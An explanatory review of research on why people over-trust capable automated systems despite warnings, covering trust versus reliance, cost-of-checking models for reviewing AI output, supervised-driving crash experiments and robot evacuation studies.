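# Why People Over-Trust a Capable System That Warns It May Fail

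## What does it mean to trust a machine too much, and what counts as a warning?

Over-trust in automation means trusting a machine beyond what it can do in the situation at hand. Researchers have studied it in cockpits, ships and control rooms, and more recently in cars, robots and chatbots. Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI assistant read supplier invoices and report the totals. A line under the answer box reads "This assistant can make mistakes." From Monday to Thursday the bookkeeper checks forty totals against the invoices, and all are right. On Friday the bookkeeper pays the total the assistant reports without opening the invoice, and the total is wrong.

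Whether the bookkeeper acted badly depends on how often the assistant errs, how much a wrong payment costs and how long it takes to open an invoice. Judging this also requires separating what the bookkeeper thought of the assistant from what the bookkeeper did with its figure.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Vulnerability matters because someone who loses nothing when the machine fails has no need to trust it. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or leaving it in control.

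Lee and See linked trust to behaviour through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Behaviour also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes too long. People can also follow a system they do not much trust by mistake. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people can also do so to escape responsibility for the decision.

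Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs. Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose the assistant reads 99% of printed invoices correctly but only 70% of handwritten ones. A bookkeeper who expects 95% from both trusts it slightly too little on printed invoices and far too much on handwritten ones. Lee and See call this a lack of resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Good resolution is hard to achieve with current AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described its abilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones, so success on one task is weak evidence about the next.

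Errors of reliance run in both directions. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these two failures misuse and disuse. Recent work on AI advice mostly says over-reliance and under-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define both by whether the advice was right:

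| | User follows the system | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance: the bookkeeper pays the correct total | Under-reliance: the bookkeeper throws out a correct total |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance: the bookkeeper pays a wrong total | Appropriate refusal: the bookkeeper rejects a wrong total |

The table does not include trust. A person who over-trusts a machine may never over-rely on it if it happens not to fail, and even a person with well-calibrated trust will sometimes over-rely.

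Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think that sorting by outcome is a poor way to judge people's reliance on AI. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, and a user is right 80 times in 100 and can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, the user's best policy is to follow the assistant every time. Sorting by outcome would still count five cases of over-reliance. It also produces a contradiction in published experiments. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but most of the errors come from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

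Guo and colleagues therefore compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They measure how often the person goes with the AI when the two disagree. A person over-relies if they do so more often than the rational decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues then separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the performance lost by following it on the wrong occasions. Most studies still count outcomes, as the table does, which does not by itself show that the person should have acted otherwise.

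### Four names for the errors

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which shows when people favour its output "even in the face of contradictory information". Complacency is checking a reliable machine less often than its remaining error rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

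In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from trusting a machine too much. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a gauge in the red because no alert appeared. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence in plain view, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alert.

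In alarm research, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* separates compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on while it is silent. Studies of AI advice use "reliance" more broadly, to cover both.

### Three kinds of warning, and one thing that is not a warning

A general warning is a statement, made in advance or shown all the time, that the system has limits or can be wrong. The line under the bookkeeper's answer box is an example. It looks the same whether the total is right or wrong, so the bookkeeper cannot use it to decide which invoice to open.

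A case-specific warning marks one particular output or situation as doubtful. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used both general and case-specific warnings in a study of 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's readings of skin-lesion photographs. Before starting, one group received a general warning that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the AI's prediction. Every photograph also came with a reliability score from 0 to 100, which reflected how closely the image resembled the model's training data. In one type of case, the AI gave a confident melanoma score of 98, but a reliability score of 11 served as a case-specific warning.

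A take-over request is an alarm that signals the user to take control immediately. For example, a car that can no longer detect the lane markings sounds a chime and displays a flashing message to take the wheel. The main difficulty is acting in time, because the driver has only seconds. Many systems can also fail without an alarm. In supervised automation, the system does the task while a person must watch and step in without being prompted, so a driver who waits for the chime has misunderstood their role.

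Seeing a system make a mistake is different from being warned that it may. If the bookkeeper had caught a wrong total on Wednesday, the error would have been evidence of a fault, perhaps better evidence than any notice, but nobody would have issued it as a warning. The bookkeeper would have had to spot the error, recognize that the assistant had made it, and work out whether it was likely to happen again. An experiment in which people watch a robot fail therefore tests something different from one in which an experimenter tells them it can fail.

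### When is it a mistake to ignore a warning?

Three quantities decide the matter: the chance of failure given the warning, the cost of failure and the cost of checking. If a check always catches the fault, it pays when

chance of failure × cost of failure > cost of checking.

Real checks are less thorough, and they take longer the more thorough they are. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out that version for people who review AI drafts. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes it costs someone later if it slips through. At the outset each minute of checking has a chance of about *q*/*κ* of turning up an error, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is worth starting when the expected saving exceeds the minute spent,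 which is when

*q* > *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, the threshold error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A reviewer needs to check a system only if it errs more often than that. Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so a reviewer should spend about eleven and a half minutes on a system with ten times the threshold rate.

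The three kinds of warning affect this calculation differently. A general warning appears on every output, so it doesn't show which ones are more likely to be wrong. It can correct a user who thought the system was infallible, but it doesn't change the calculation for someone who already knows the error rate. The bookkeeper may reasonably ignore the notice if the assistant errs on one invoice in a thousand, but if it errs on one in twenty, not checking is a mistake with or without the notice.

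A case-specific warning does change the chance that an answer is wrong, and how much depends on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose an assistant errs on 0.5% of invoices, just under Lijo's threshold, and flags 80% of its wrong totals and 4% of its right ones. A flagged total then has about a 9% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one about a 0.1% chance. The bookkeeper should open every flagged invoice and may skip the others. If the assistant instead flagged 40% of its right totals, a flagged total would have only a 1% chance of being wrong and would barely be worth checking. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much neglect of automation on false alarms like these. They argued that designers set alarms without considering how rare the real danger is, and users stop heeding them.

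*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) presents an extreme case of the argument from computer security. Browsers warned users about faulty certificates, the files that vouch for a website's identity, and as far as Herley could determine, every such warning that users saw was a false alarm. Herley also calculated how much time a precaution can justify. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, following advice against it should take each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day, because anything longer would waste more time than the attack does.

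That defence of ignoring warnings holds only where failures do little harm or are very rare. The losses in Herley's examples were mostly small sums that banks refunded. A collision does so much harm that even a tiny chance of one justifies a look at the road. Skipping the check may also harm someone else, so a choice that is sensible for the user can be bad overall. The case for heeding a take-over request is clear, because failure is likely, the potential harm is severe and looking up takes almost no effort. Drivers who miss one may have run out of time rather than ignored it.

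The sum depends on the true chance of failure, which users can only estimate. A run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. By Lijo's calculation, a user would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that a system errs less than 0.85% of the time, the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile in Lijo's example. By the same formula, the bookkeeper's forty clean results rule out only error rates above about 7%, more than eight times that threshold.

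Overestimating a system's reliability is also worse than underestimating it. With Lijo's figures, a reviewer who thinks a fairly error-prone system is ten times better than it is saves about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 once the missed errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times worse loses about seven. These results come from a model, and Lijo's one experiment used an AI as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how people check.

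### What people say and what people do

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting decisions. Skitka's report describes an early case in which the two did not match. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aided students were told beforehand that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate, which is about as clear as a general warning gets. They took the warning in and even underestimated the aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when it was 94%. Yet on six occasions when the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it. On six other events that the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18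 for students flying without it.

These students under-trusted the aid in their own estimates but over-relied on it when it was wrong. The aid still helped them overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 events against 83.68 for the unaided group. But the accurate instruments were on the same screen, so the students could have checked the aid with little more than a glance away from a demanding steering task.

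The same gap appears with chatbots. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on their answers rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings and behaviour mostly moved together across the paper's experiments, and when they differed, the ratings usually responded more to the quality of the advice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found that students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, partly because asking the AI was socially easier.

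A warning can therefore lower people's stated trust in a machine without changing how they use it. The skin-lesion study recorded only judgments, so its results concern trust. Its participants also had trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about any single rating. Raees and Papangelis included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 22 of 729 search results qualified. Counting how often people agree with an AI is not enough either, because someone who accepts every answer from an accurate system will score well without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. To see whether a warning worked, a study has to record what people did when the system was wrong and whether they still followed it when it was right.

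## Do drivers act when a capable car has told them what it cannot do?

Many cars on sale can stay in a lane and keep a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver remains responsible for everything. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, a form of supervised automation. Manufacturers know some of its failings beforehand, and a car's manual may warn that the system can miss an object lying in the lane. Several research teams have given drivers such a warning, let them use a car that drove well, and then staged an emergency.

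### Half an hour of good driving, then a bag in the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Their crash figures come from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later used videos of the same 76 drivers to time each driver's reactions.

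Before the drive, 16 of them read instructions and 60 had more detailed classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise the car continuously, as they would in normal driving, and to intervene whenever needed. The drivers could override the system at any time by steering or braking. The instructions stressed what the system could not do and gave examples of situations that would need the driver, such as potholes and objects in the lane. This warning was general, but far more exact than a notice that a system can make mistakes, because it named the hazard the drivers were about to meet.

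During the drive, a test leader in the back seat watched the driver's eyes on video and triggered a reminder in the instrument panel after repeated or long glances away from the road. One version read "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road". Drivers who ignored a reminder got a more insistent one, such as one with a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a separate reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

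The test car, a Volvo XC90, followed a robot-controlled car along a rural-road track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the two cars came through a curve and over a crest, and an object became visible in the lane about 206 metres, or 11 seconds, ahead. The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and a balloon representing a stationary car for others. The lead car hid the object again when the road straightened, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The test car did not brake or give any warning.

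Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Victor and colleagues found that the reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended, but concluded that the drivers who crashed had failed to understand that they needed to act.

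### They noticed the object and waited

After the event, each driver rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Pipkorn and colleagues sorted the drivers into 46 with high trust, 26 with low trust and four in between. All 21 crashes happened in the high-trust group, so nearly half of those drivers crashed.

The timings suggest that high-trust and low-trust drivers differed more in when they acted than in when they were first surprised. High-trust drivers first showed surprise a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, and low-trust drivers 7.3 seconds before, which is no real difference. Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel, those with low trust took hold of it 2.4 seconds before reaching the object, and those with high trust only 1.2 seconds before. Low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and high-trust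 drivers 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds.

In *What were they thinking?*, Gustavsson, Victor and colleagues (2018) analysed the drivers' accounts of the event. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been instructed otherwise, and 77% said they had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to do anything.

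Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what the drivers expected. As a car approaches an object, the object grows in the driver's view, which is called looming. Drivers who expect to steer or brake themselves respond when the object has grown only a little, but drivers who expect the car to deal with it wait longer, because they would see the same growth just before a working system stepped in. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) in which the car ahead braked and the automatic distance control failed without alerting the driver. Drivers using that control braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic and so gave them no reason to wait.

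Expecting the car to act did not always lead to a crash. Most high-trust drivers had expected it to intervene, yet 25 high-trust drivers steered clear. Part of the difference may lie in how attentive they had been over the previous half hour. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) found three habits during those 30 minutes that went with a later crash: looking little at the road ahead, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on its centre, and responding slowly to the attention reminders. The first was the most common, present in 70% of those who crashed. So earlier attention still mattered, even though these drivers had their eyes on the object at the end. A driver who has been tracking the distance to the lead car all along may read the situation sooner than one who has just looked up.

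Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no visible difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%), and holding the wheel did not lead to earlier steering. Because the groups were small, the data are compatible with the rule cutting the crash rate by up to 17 percentage points or raising it by up to 25, so the result shows mainly that drivers holding the wheel can still crash. The result also applies to an object straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers in that experiment intervened more successfully when the car responded to ignored attention reminders by requiring hands on the wheel.

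### How much of this was trust in the car?

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the event may have influenced their ratings. Those who hit the garbage bag may have reported high trust because it gave them a comfortable explanation for the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Hindsight can't easily account for all of it, since the 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the object had no crash to explain. There is also some experimental evidence. In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) manipulated drivers' trust beforehand, and the higher-trust drivers had more collisions.

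The team simulated the car's automation using the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly does the work that participants attribute to the machine. The drivers experienced half an hour of very steady driving, perhaps steadier than a real system would have managed, which gave them fewer reasons to doubt the car. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would trust a car less, and steer more, if it held its lane less precisely. The 28% figure therefore applies to a highly reliable system, and a less steady one might produce fewer such crashes.

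A safety driver and a test leader sat in the back, and participants could reasonably have assumed that Volvo would not let them come to harm on a closed track. If so, waiting showed trust in the people running the experiment as much as in the car. Hitting a garbage bag also does little harm, and a driver might prefer it to a sharp swerve. The results with the balloon car count against that last explanation, because 8 of the 30 drivers who met it crashed, almost the same rate as the 13 of 46 who met the bag. Drivers noticed the balloon car about two seconds earlier than the bag but did not steer significantly earlier.

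A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers warned all 76 drivers. Without an unwarned group, the study cannot show whether the warning prevented any crashes. The warning nearly halved the number of crashes if half of unwarned drivers would have hit the object, but had no effect if 28% would have. The other 30 of the 106 drivers, who took part in the first experiment, cannot serve as a comparison group because neither the crash figure nor the later analysis of reactions includes them. The results do show that more than a quarter of the drivers hit the object despite a clear, specific warning followed by reminders to pay attention. With 76 drivers, the true rate could be between about 19% and 39%.

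None of the 76 met the object while driving by hand, either. A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, makes that comparison for other hazards, by day and after dark. It compared people driving by hand with people supervising a car that let them take their hands off the wheel. When a hazard developed, the supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left less time before a collision. Most people driving by hand responded to hazards proactively. Yet automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard. The one significant difference involved a pedestrian who did not step into the road, and the researchers suspected it was due to chance, because the scene had looked the same until then as when the pedestrian did step out. This resembles the Volvo finding in that automation delayed what people did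 more clearly than what they saw. But the experiment compared levels of automation, so it measured the delay that a warning would have to overcome, not the effect of a warning.

### Telling drivers just beforehand, and telling them different things

One possible weakness of the Volvo warning is that it came half an hour before the danger. Loeb and colleagues shortened the interval in *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*, a simulator study described in *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation*, an article by the simulator company FAAC. Immediately before driving, participants heard that such systems depend on a human who can take full control at a moment's notice, and that they themselves were responsible for avoiding crashes. They then took several 10-to-15-minute drives. At some point, on a curve at about 30 mph, the car lost track of the lane markings and steered into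 oncoming traffic.

By then 88% of the drivers had their hands off the wheel, and almost half had their feet away from the pedals. In the experimental group, 53% crashed. Almost all the drivers aged 65 or over crashed, and 44% of these older drivers could not react at all, compared with 6% of the younger drivers.

The crash rate is higher than Volvo's, but it is weaker evidence that people disregarded the warning. The drivers had 2.2 seconds before impact. FAAC puts an average driver's reaction time at 0.75 to 1 second, which leaves little more than a second to find the wheel and turn it. Some who crashed may have understood at once but been too slow. Hand position is better evidence, because drivers chose it with no time pressure, minutes after hearing that they might have to take control in an instant. Even so, without an unwarned group for comparison, the study can't show how many drivers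 kept their hands on the wheel because of the warning.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute came closest to such a comparison in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They trained 96 drivers with one of two descriptions of the same car's steering system. The cautious version included the warning "you will likely need to intervene" and described curves and worn lane markings as conditions the system might struggle with. The confident version included the statement "you may need to intervene in rare circumstances" and described the car as able to handle most highway curves.

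The team had also modified the car, an Infiniti Q50, to steer at two levels of ability. At the high level it held the centre of the lane and managed most curves, while at the low level it sometimes wandered from side to side and could not take curves without help. A quarter of the drivers had each combination of training and steering level, so the training matched the car for half of them and contradicted it for the other half.

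Participants each drove 36 miles on public roads and then moved to a test track, where they made repeated runs at 40 mph while texting, watching a video or only driving. The seventh run included a surprise event with no alert. In one version, a safety driver used hidden controls in the back seat to steer the car over the right-hand lane marking. In the other, a car ahead swerved away to reveal another that had braked hard from 40 to 20 mph.

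How the training described the car affected whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel. On public roads, the odds that a driver's hands were off the wheel most of the time were 3.1 times as high after the confident training as after the cautious training, whichever level the steering was set to. The ratio was the same in the seconds before the surprise. The warning worked in this case, because drivers who expected to intervene stayed readier to do so, even when the car was more capable than they had been told. On the test track, drivers of the capable car also looked away from the road more after the confident training than after the cautious training, by about six percentage points.

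However, training had no significant effect on how quickly drivers responded when a slow car unexpectedly appeared ahead. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. Several drivers in every group were attentive but did not brake when the slow car appeared, and said afterwards that they had wanted to "see what the car would do".

The results for hands and reactions are too close to support the conclusion that warnings change habits but fail in an emergency. The effect on hands only just reached significance, with a plausible range for the odds ratio from 1.0, which means no effect, to above 9, and it disappeared over the test-track runs as a whole. The effect on reactions only just missed significance, since a difference as large as the one between the two trainings would turn up by chance about nine times in a hundred.

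The design also gave the training little chance to matter in half the emergencies. The two descriptions differed only in what they said about steering, but the slow car ahead was for the cruise control to handle, which was the same for everyone and could slow the car in that situation. Drivers who waited to see what it would do took a risk, but no one had told them it would fail, and it didn't. Both groups also heard that they might have to intervene, so the experiment compares a strong warning with a weak one.

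The surprise had a clearer effect than the training. Afterwards, the odds that drivers had their hands off the wheel fell by half, and they looked away from the road less, particularly during the videos. But their ratings of trust in the steering rose over the four hours and did not fall significantly after the surprise. This is another case in which a questionnaire would not have shown a change in reliance.

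### When the car asks for help

A driver who is warned before the drive must remember the warning and recognize the situation it described. A take-over request requires neither, because it comes when the driver has to act. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) tested one in *Automation Aftereffects*, with 17 drivers on a track near Gothenburg. This time the simulated system was a traffic-jam pilot, which takes full responsibility while it is on, and the drivers played a game on a tablet. Before a stretch of simulated roadworks marked out with cones, the car sounded a tone, tightened the seat belt and displayed "Autopilot ending". Drivers had six seconds to switch the system off by holding down two buttons on the wheel. If they didn't, the display would announce that the car was moving to a safe stop.

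Every driver took over, and nobody crashed. On average, they needed 2.9 seconds to take over after a short spell of automation and 3.5 seconds after a longer one. Much of that difference came from four drivers who released the buttons too soon and had to press them again. The drivers began steering around the cones no later than when they had been driving by hand, and somewhat earlier after the short spell. However, they drove through slightly faster and with sharper movements.

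Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, set this experiment beside the one with the object in the lane and concluded that drivers seem able to resume control safely when the car can prompt them before the danger comes into view. The two experiments shared a research group, a staged form of automation and a lead car that moved aside, but they differed in much more than the alarm:

| | Object in the lane | Roadworks |
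|---|---|---|
| Driver's role | Watch the road and step in unprompted | Play a game until called |
| Signal from the car | None | Request 9–11 seconds before the cones |
| Automation before the hazard | 30 minutes | 4.5 and 14 minutes |
| Familiarity with the hazard | None | Driven through twice by hand |
| Drivers | 76 | 17, all Volvo employees |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If each of the 17 drivers had run a 28% risk, the chance of all of them escaping would be about 0.4%. The other differences between the experiments are more plausible explanations. The drivers knew about the cones and how to get round them, and had practised switching the system off. They also met the roadworks on lap after lap, so they had rehearsed what the request required. Getting round the cones took careful steering, whereas avoiding the object in the lane took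 an emergency manoeuvre. The drivers also did not have to decide whose job it was to respond, because the car was fully in charge until the request and they were fully in charge after it. In the earlier experiment, car and driver shared the task, so drivers could have supposed that the car would deal with the object.

The request also came five to seven seconds before the lead car moved aside and revealed the cones, so most drivers were holding the wheel before they had anything to avoid. Pipkorn and colleagues think this timing may explain why their drivers did better than those in several simulator experiments, where the request and the hazard arrived together and drivers steered later than they would have when driving manually. In a simulator study by Banks and Stanton (2016), described by Russell and colleagues, nearly a quarter of drivers did not regain control after a request. The display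 had confused them about whether they or the car were driving, and the instructions had presented the request as a sign that the system was having difficulty, not that it had failed.

A cleaner test would repeat the original scenario, with the same bag, half hour and instructions, but give only some of the drivers an alarm. Pipkorn and colleagues propose adding such a prompt and predict that drivers would respond earlier if it came earlier. A further group that did not receive the instructions would show what effect the warning in them has.

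Even if the alarm worked perfectly in such a test, a real car could sound it only for a hazard it had detected. Research papers use the word "limit" both for situations the car warns about and for those it does not. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a pair of studies on repeated exposure to an automated car, uses "system limit" for a boundary that the car announces with a take-over request before switching off. In Pipkorn's thesis, a limitation can be something the system was never designed to detect, which is stated in the manual but triggers no warning from the car. The bag in the lane was of this second kind. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes what seems to be another example, a night-time collision in December 2022 in which a car with driving assistance switched on ran into an engineering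 vehicle at a temporary construction site without having issued any prompt. For hazards like these, the driver has only the advance warning and what they can see through the windscreen.

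## Do people follow a robot they have just seen fail?

The drivers on the Volvo test track had been told what the car could not do, but had seen it drive well for half an hour. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) instead let people watch a robot make mistakes, then minutes later gave them the choice of following it out of a building that seemed to be on fire. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it guide them badly.

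### The evacuation experiment

The participants were mostly students. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. They also knew that the researchers were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, but nobody mentioned an emergency.

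A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led 13 people straight to the conference room, but with the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), participants opened the door to find a robot standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that evacuees usually leave by the door they entered, so following the robot meant going against a strong habit as well as the signs.

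The figure of 26 out of 26 leaves out four of the 30 people who started. Two never left the conference room and the researchers dropped two more, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). The groups were also small. If poor guidance had cut the true rate of following to 80%, all 13 people in that group would still have followed about one time in 18. The experiment can therefore rule out a large effect of the robot's mistakes, but not a moderate one.

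Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds. The back exit was real, so nobody in the main experiment was harmed by taking the robot's advice. The familiar way out led through smoke, and a robot that takes a detour to a meeting room may still be able to guide people to an exit. Gizmodo Australia similarly suggested that people may have assumed the robot was programmed to pick the best exit. The result shows that people gave the earlier mistakes little weight, but whether that was too little depends on how well a bad tour predicts a robot's ability to guide people to a fire exit.

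### What happened when someone said the robot was broken

The team then ran 16 more people through three variations:

| Condition | People | What went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good guidance | 13 | Nothing | All followed |
| Poor guidance | 13 | Wrong room, then two circles | All followed |
| Broken robot and immobilised robot | 5 in each | The robot stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down | 9 or 10 of the 10 followed |
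| Dark room | 6 | During the alarm, the robot pointed into a dark room partly blocked by furniture | 2 went in, 2 stayed beside the robot, 2 left by the marked exit |

The count is uncertain because two sources differ by one person. Robinette told R&D World that three of the 42 participants left by the marked exit, but *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) implies that only two did.

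Participants were explicitly told of a failure only when the experimenter said the robot had broken down. When the robot circled a room or pointed into a dark one, it performed badly but gave no warning. The evidence that people disregard a warning about a robot therefore comes from about ten participants. If nine of them followed the robot, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

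The remark was also a weak warning. It described a past breakdown but did not include an instruction to ignore the robot if people met it again. The robot was lit up and pointing when they next saw it, so they could reasonably have assumed that someone had repaired it.

The dark room produced a different result, although summaries of the experiment tend to combine it with the others. Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who saw some failure "followed or stood by the robot", a figure that includes people who stood by it without following it. Only two of the six people in the dark-room condition went where the robot pointed, which meant squeezing past a couch into an unlit room. If the dark room had made no difference, a gap that large between these six and the 26 in the main experiment would have arisen by chance about four times in 10,000. All six told the researchers afterwards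 that they would not trust the robot again, according to Gizmodo Australia. So most of them did respond to a failure they could see as they decided.

### Why did they follow it?

The participants may have followed the robot because they were obeying the experimenters. Someone who has agreed to follow a robot for a study may go on following it until told to stop. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Robinette and his co-authors raised this possibility, and also that participants may have been polite to the robot. Several participants explained the danger away as part of the experiment, which gives some support to this suggestion of obedience. When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their answer from what they had just done, which makes it poor evidence of why they followed the robot.

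Several participants said they had followed the robot because of its sign, which lit up during the alarm and which they felt made the robot look legitimate. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested the effect of a robot's apparent role with no experimenter in view. They placed a remote-controlled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people on their own let the plain robot in, but 16 of 21 did when it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company.

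These students had also been warned, by signs at every entrance that discouraged them from letting strangers in and by an email less than a week earlier about thieves who got in that way. Fifteen of the individuals and groups that met the robot mentioned that it might be a bomb, and 13 of those helped it anyway. Neither the signs nor the email mentioned robots, and the experiment had no unwarned students for comparison. The students were also doing the robot a favour, whereas the evacuees depended on it for their own safety. Still, the experiment shows that giving a robot a plausible job can change what people do for it when no researcher seems to be asking.

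Another possibility is that the evacuees never compared two routes. Many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that the experiment might therefore not count as a test of trust under their own definition, which requires people to know that they have an alternative. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the participants had walked in through the other door shortly before. Booth and colleagues also describe some participants who cited the sign on the robot even though they knew of a simple way out.

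Disbelief in the fire is harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, and some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger. Someone who thinks the fire is staged risks nothing by following the robot. People who found the emergency realistic also followed it, so disbelief was not necessary. But everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so there were no non-followers to compare them with to work out how much disbelief contributed.

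### In simulations, mistakes cost the robot followers

The same group had expected a different result because of its earlier work on screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to navigate virtual mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a guide robot. In the emergency version, they told participants that their character would survive only if it reached the exit in time. After the robot guided people poorly in one round, the share choosing it fell by 50%, and trust ratings fell by about as much. If poor guidance had halved the share of people who followed the robot in the real building, the chance of all 13 following it would have been about one in 8,000.

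The stakes changed the result even on screen. When the researchers gave people a $1 bonus for speed, instead of a simulated escape, as the reason to hurry, the share choosing the robot after a bad round fell by only 30%, although people said they had lost trust in it. Some explained that a poor guide seemed better than none.

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, by Nayyar and Wagner, describes a later simulation with 480 people. A robot led each participant to a virtual meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight, and then the researchers announced an emergency. When the robot offered to lead the way out and nobody else was around, 75% of participants followed it if it had led them directly before, and 60% if it had taken the figure of eight. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be chance. When a crowd was running the other way, 45% followed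 the robot after the direct route and 12% after the figure of eight. The robot's mistakes mattered most when people could see something else to follow. That fits the accounts of the real evacuees, who had noticed little besides the robot.

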